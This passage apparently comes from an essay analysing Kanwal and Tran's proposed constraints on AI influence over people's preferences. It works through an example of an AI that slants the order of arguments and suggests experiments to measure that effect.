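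Bounded influence compares people's preferences under the AI with those under a baseline, and limits both the gap at each moment and the sum of the gaps over time. If the baseline is no AI, the gap for people like Grace at the end of the year is 0.15. A limit of 0.10 would rule out that much influence, even though some of the change came from a correct fact. If the baseline is a good human tutor who would have moved them to 0.57, the gap is only 0.03 and the AI passes. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits only distance from the baseline, so a sudden move within the limits would still pass.

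Epistemic integrity requires that the AI not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. The AI corrected Grace's belief about the benefit, so it passes. The order of the arguments also passes, because it introduces no false belief. Kanwal and Tran deliberately limit this constraint to facts, excluding moral disagreement.

The last constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, requires an AI to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. This comes closest to catching the slant, since an AI that always leads with one side may make it harder for her to take the other seriously. But Kanwal and Tran don't give a formula for the constraint. A developer could apply the earlier test for lock-in and check whether a good argument against Grace's new view can still change her mind.

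An experiment can separate the effect of the fact from the effect of the ordering, which none of the constraints clearly does. Suppose another random group gets the same facts with the arguments in reverse order and ends the year at 0.52 instead of 0.60. If the two orders have equal and opposite effects, the usual order added 0.04, and the other 0.11 of the AI's influence came from the facts and arguments themselves. This is an average for people like Grace, so we can't tell from it how much of her own change came from the order.

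Even those 0.11 points may be suspect if the AI chose only facts that favour equality. She could have heard only one side of the case even if every fact was true and her errors fell. The developer could ask people who oppose a higher weight to choose an equal number of accurate facts, then measure how much of the change remains after users read them.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with a no-AI baseline fails when their existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. Limiting change would then preserve those harmful preferences. But a developer that makes exceptions has to decide which existing views are harmful, which is the kind of judgment it asked the public to make. It could put the exceptions to a public vote before its own AI is released and can influence the voters.
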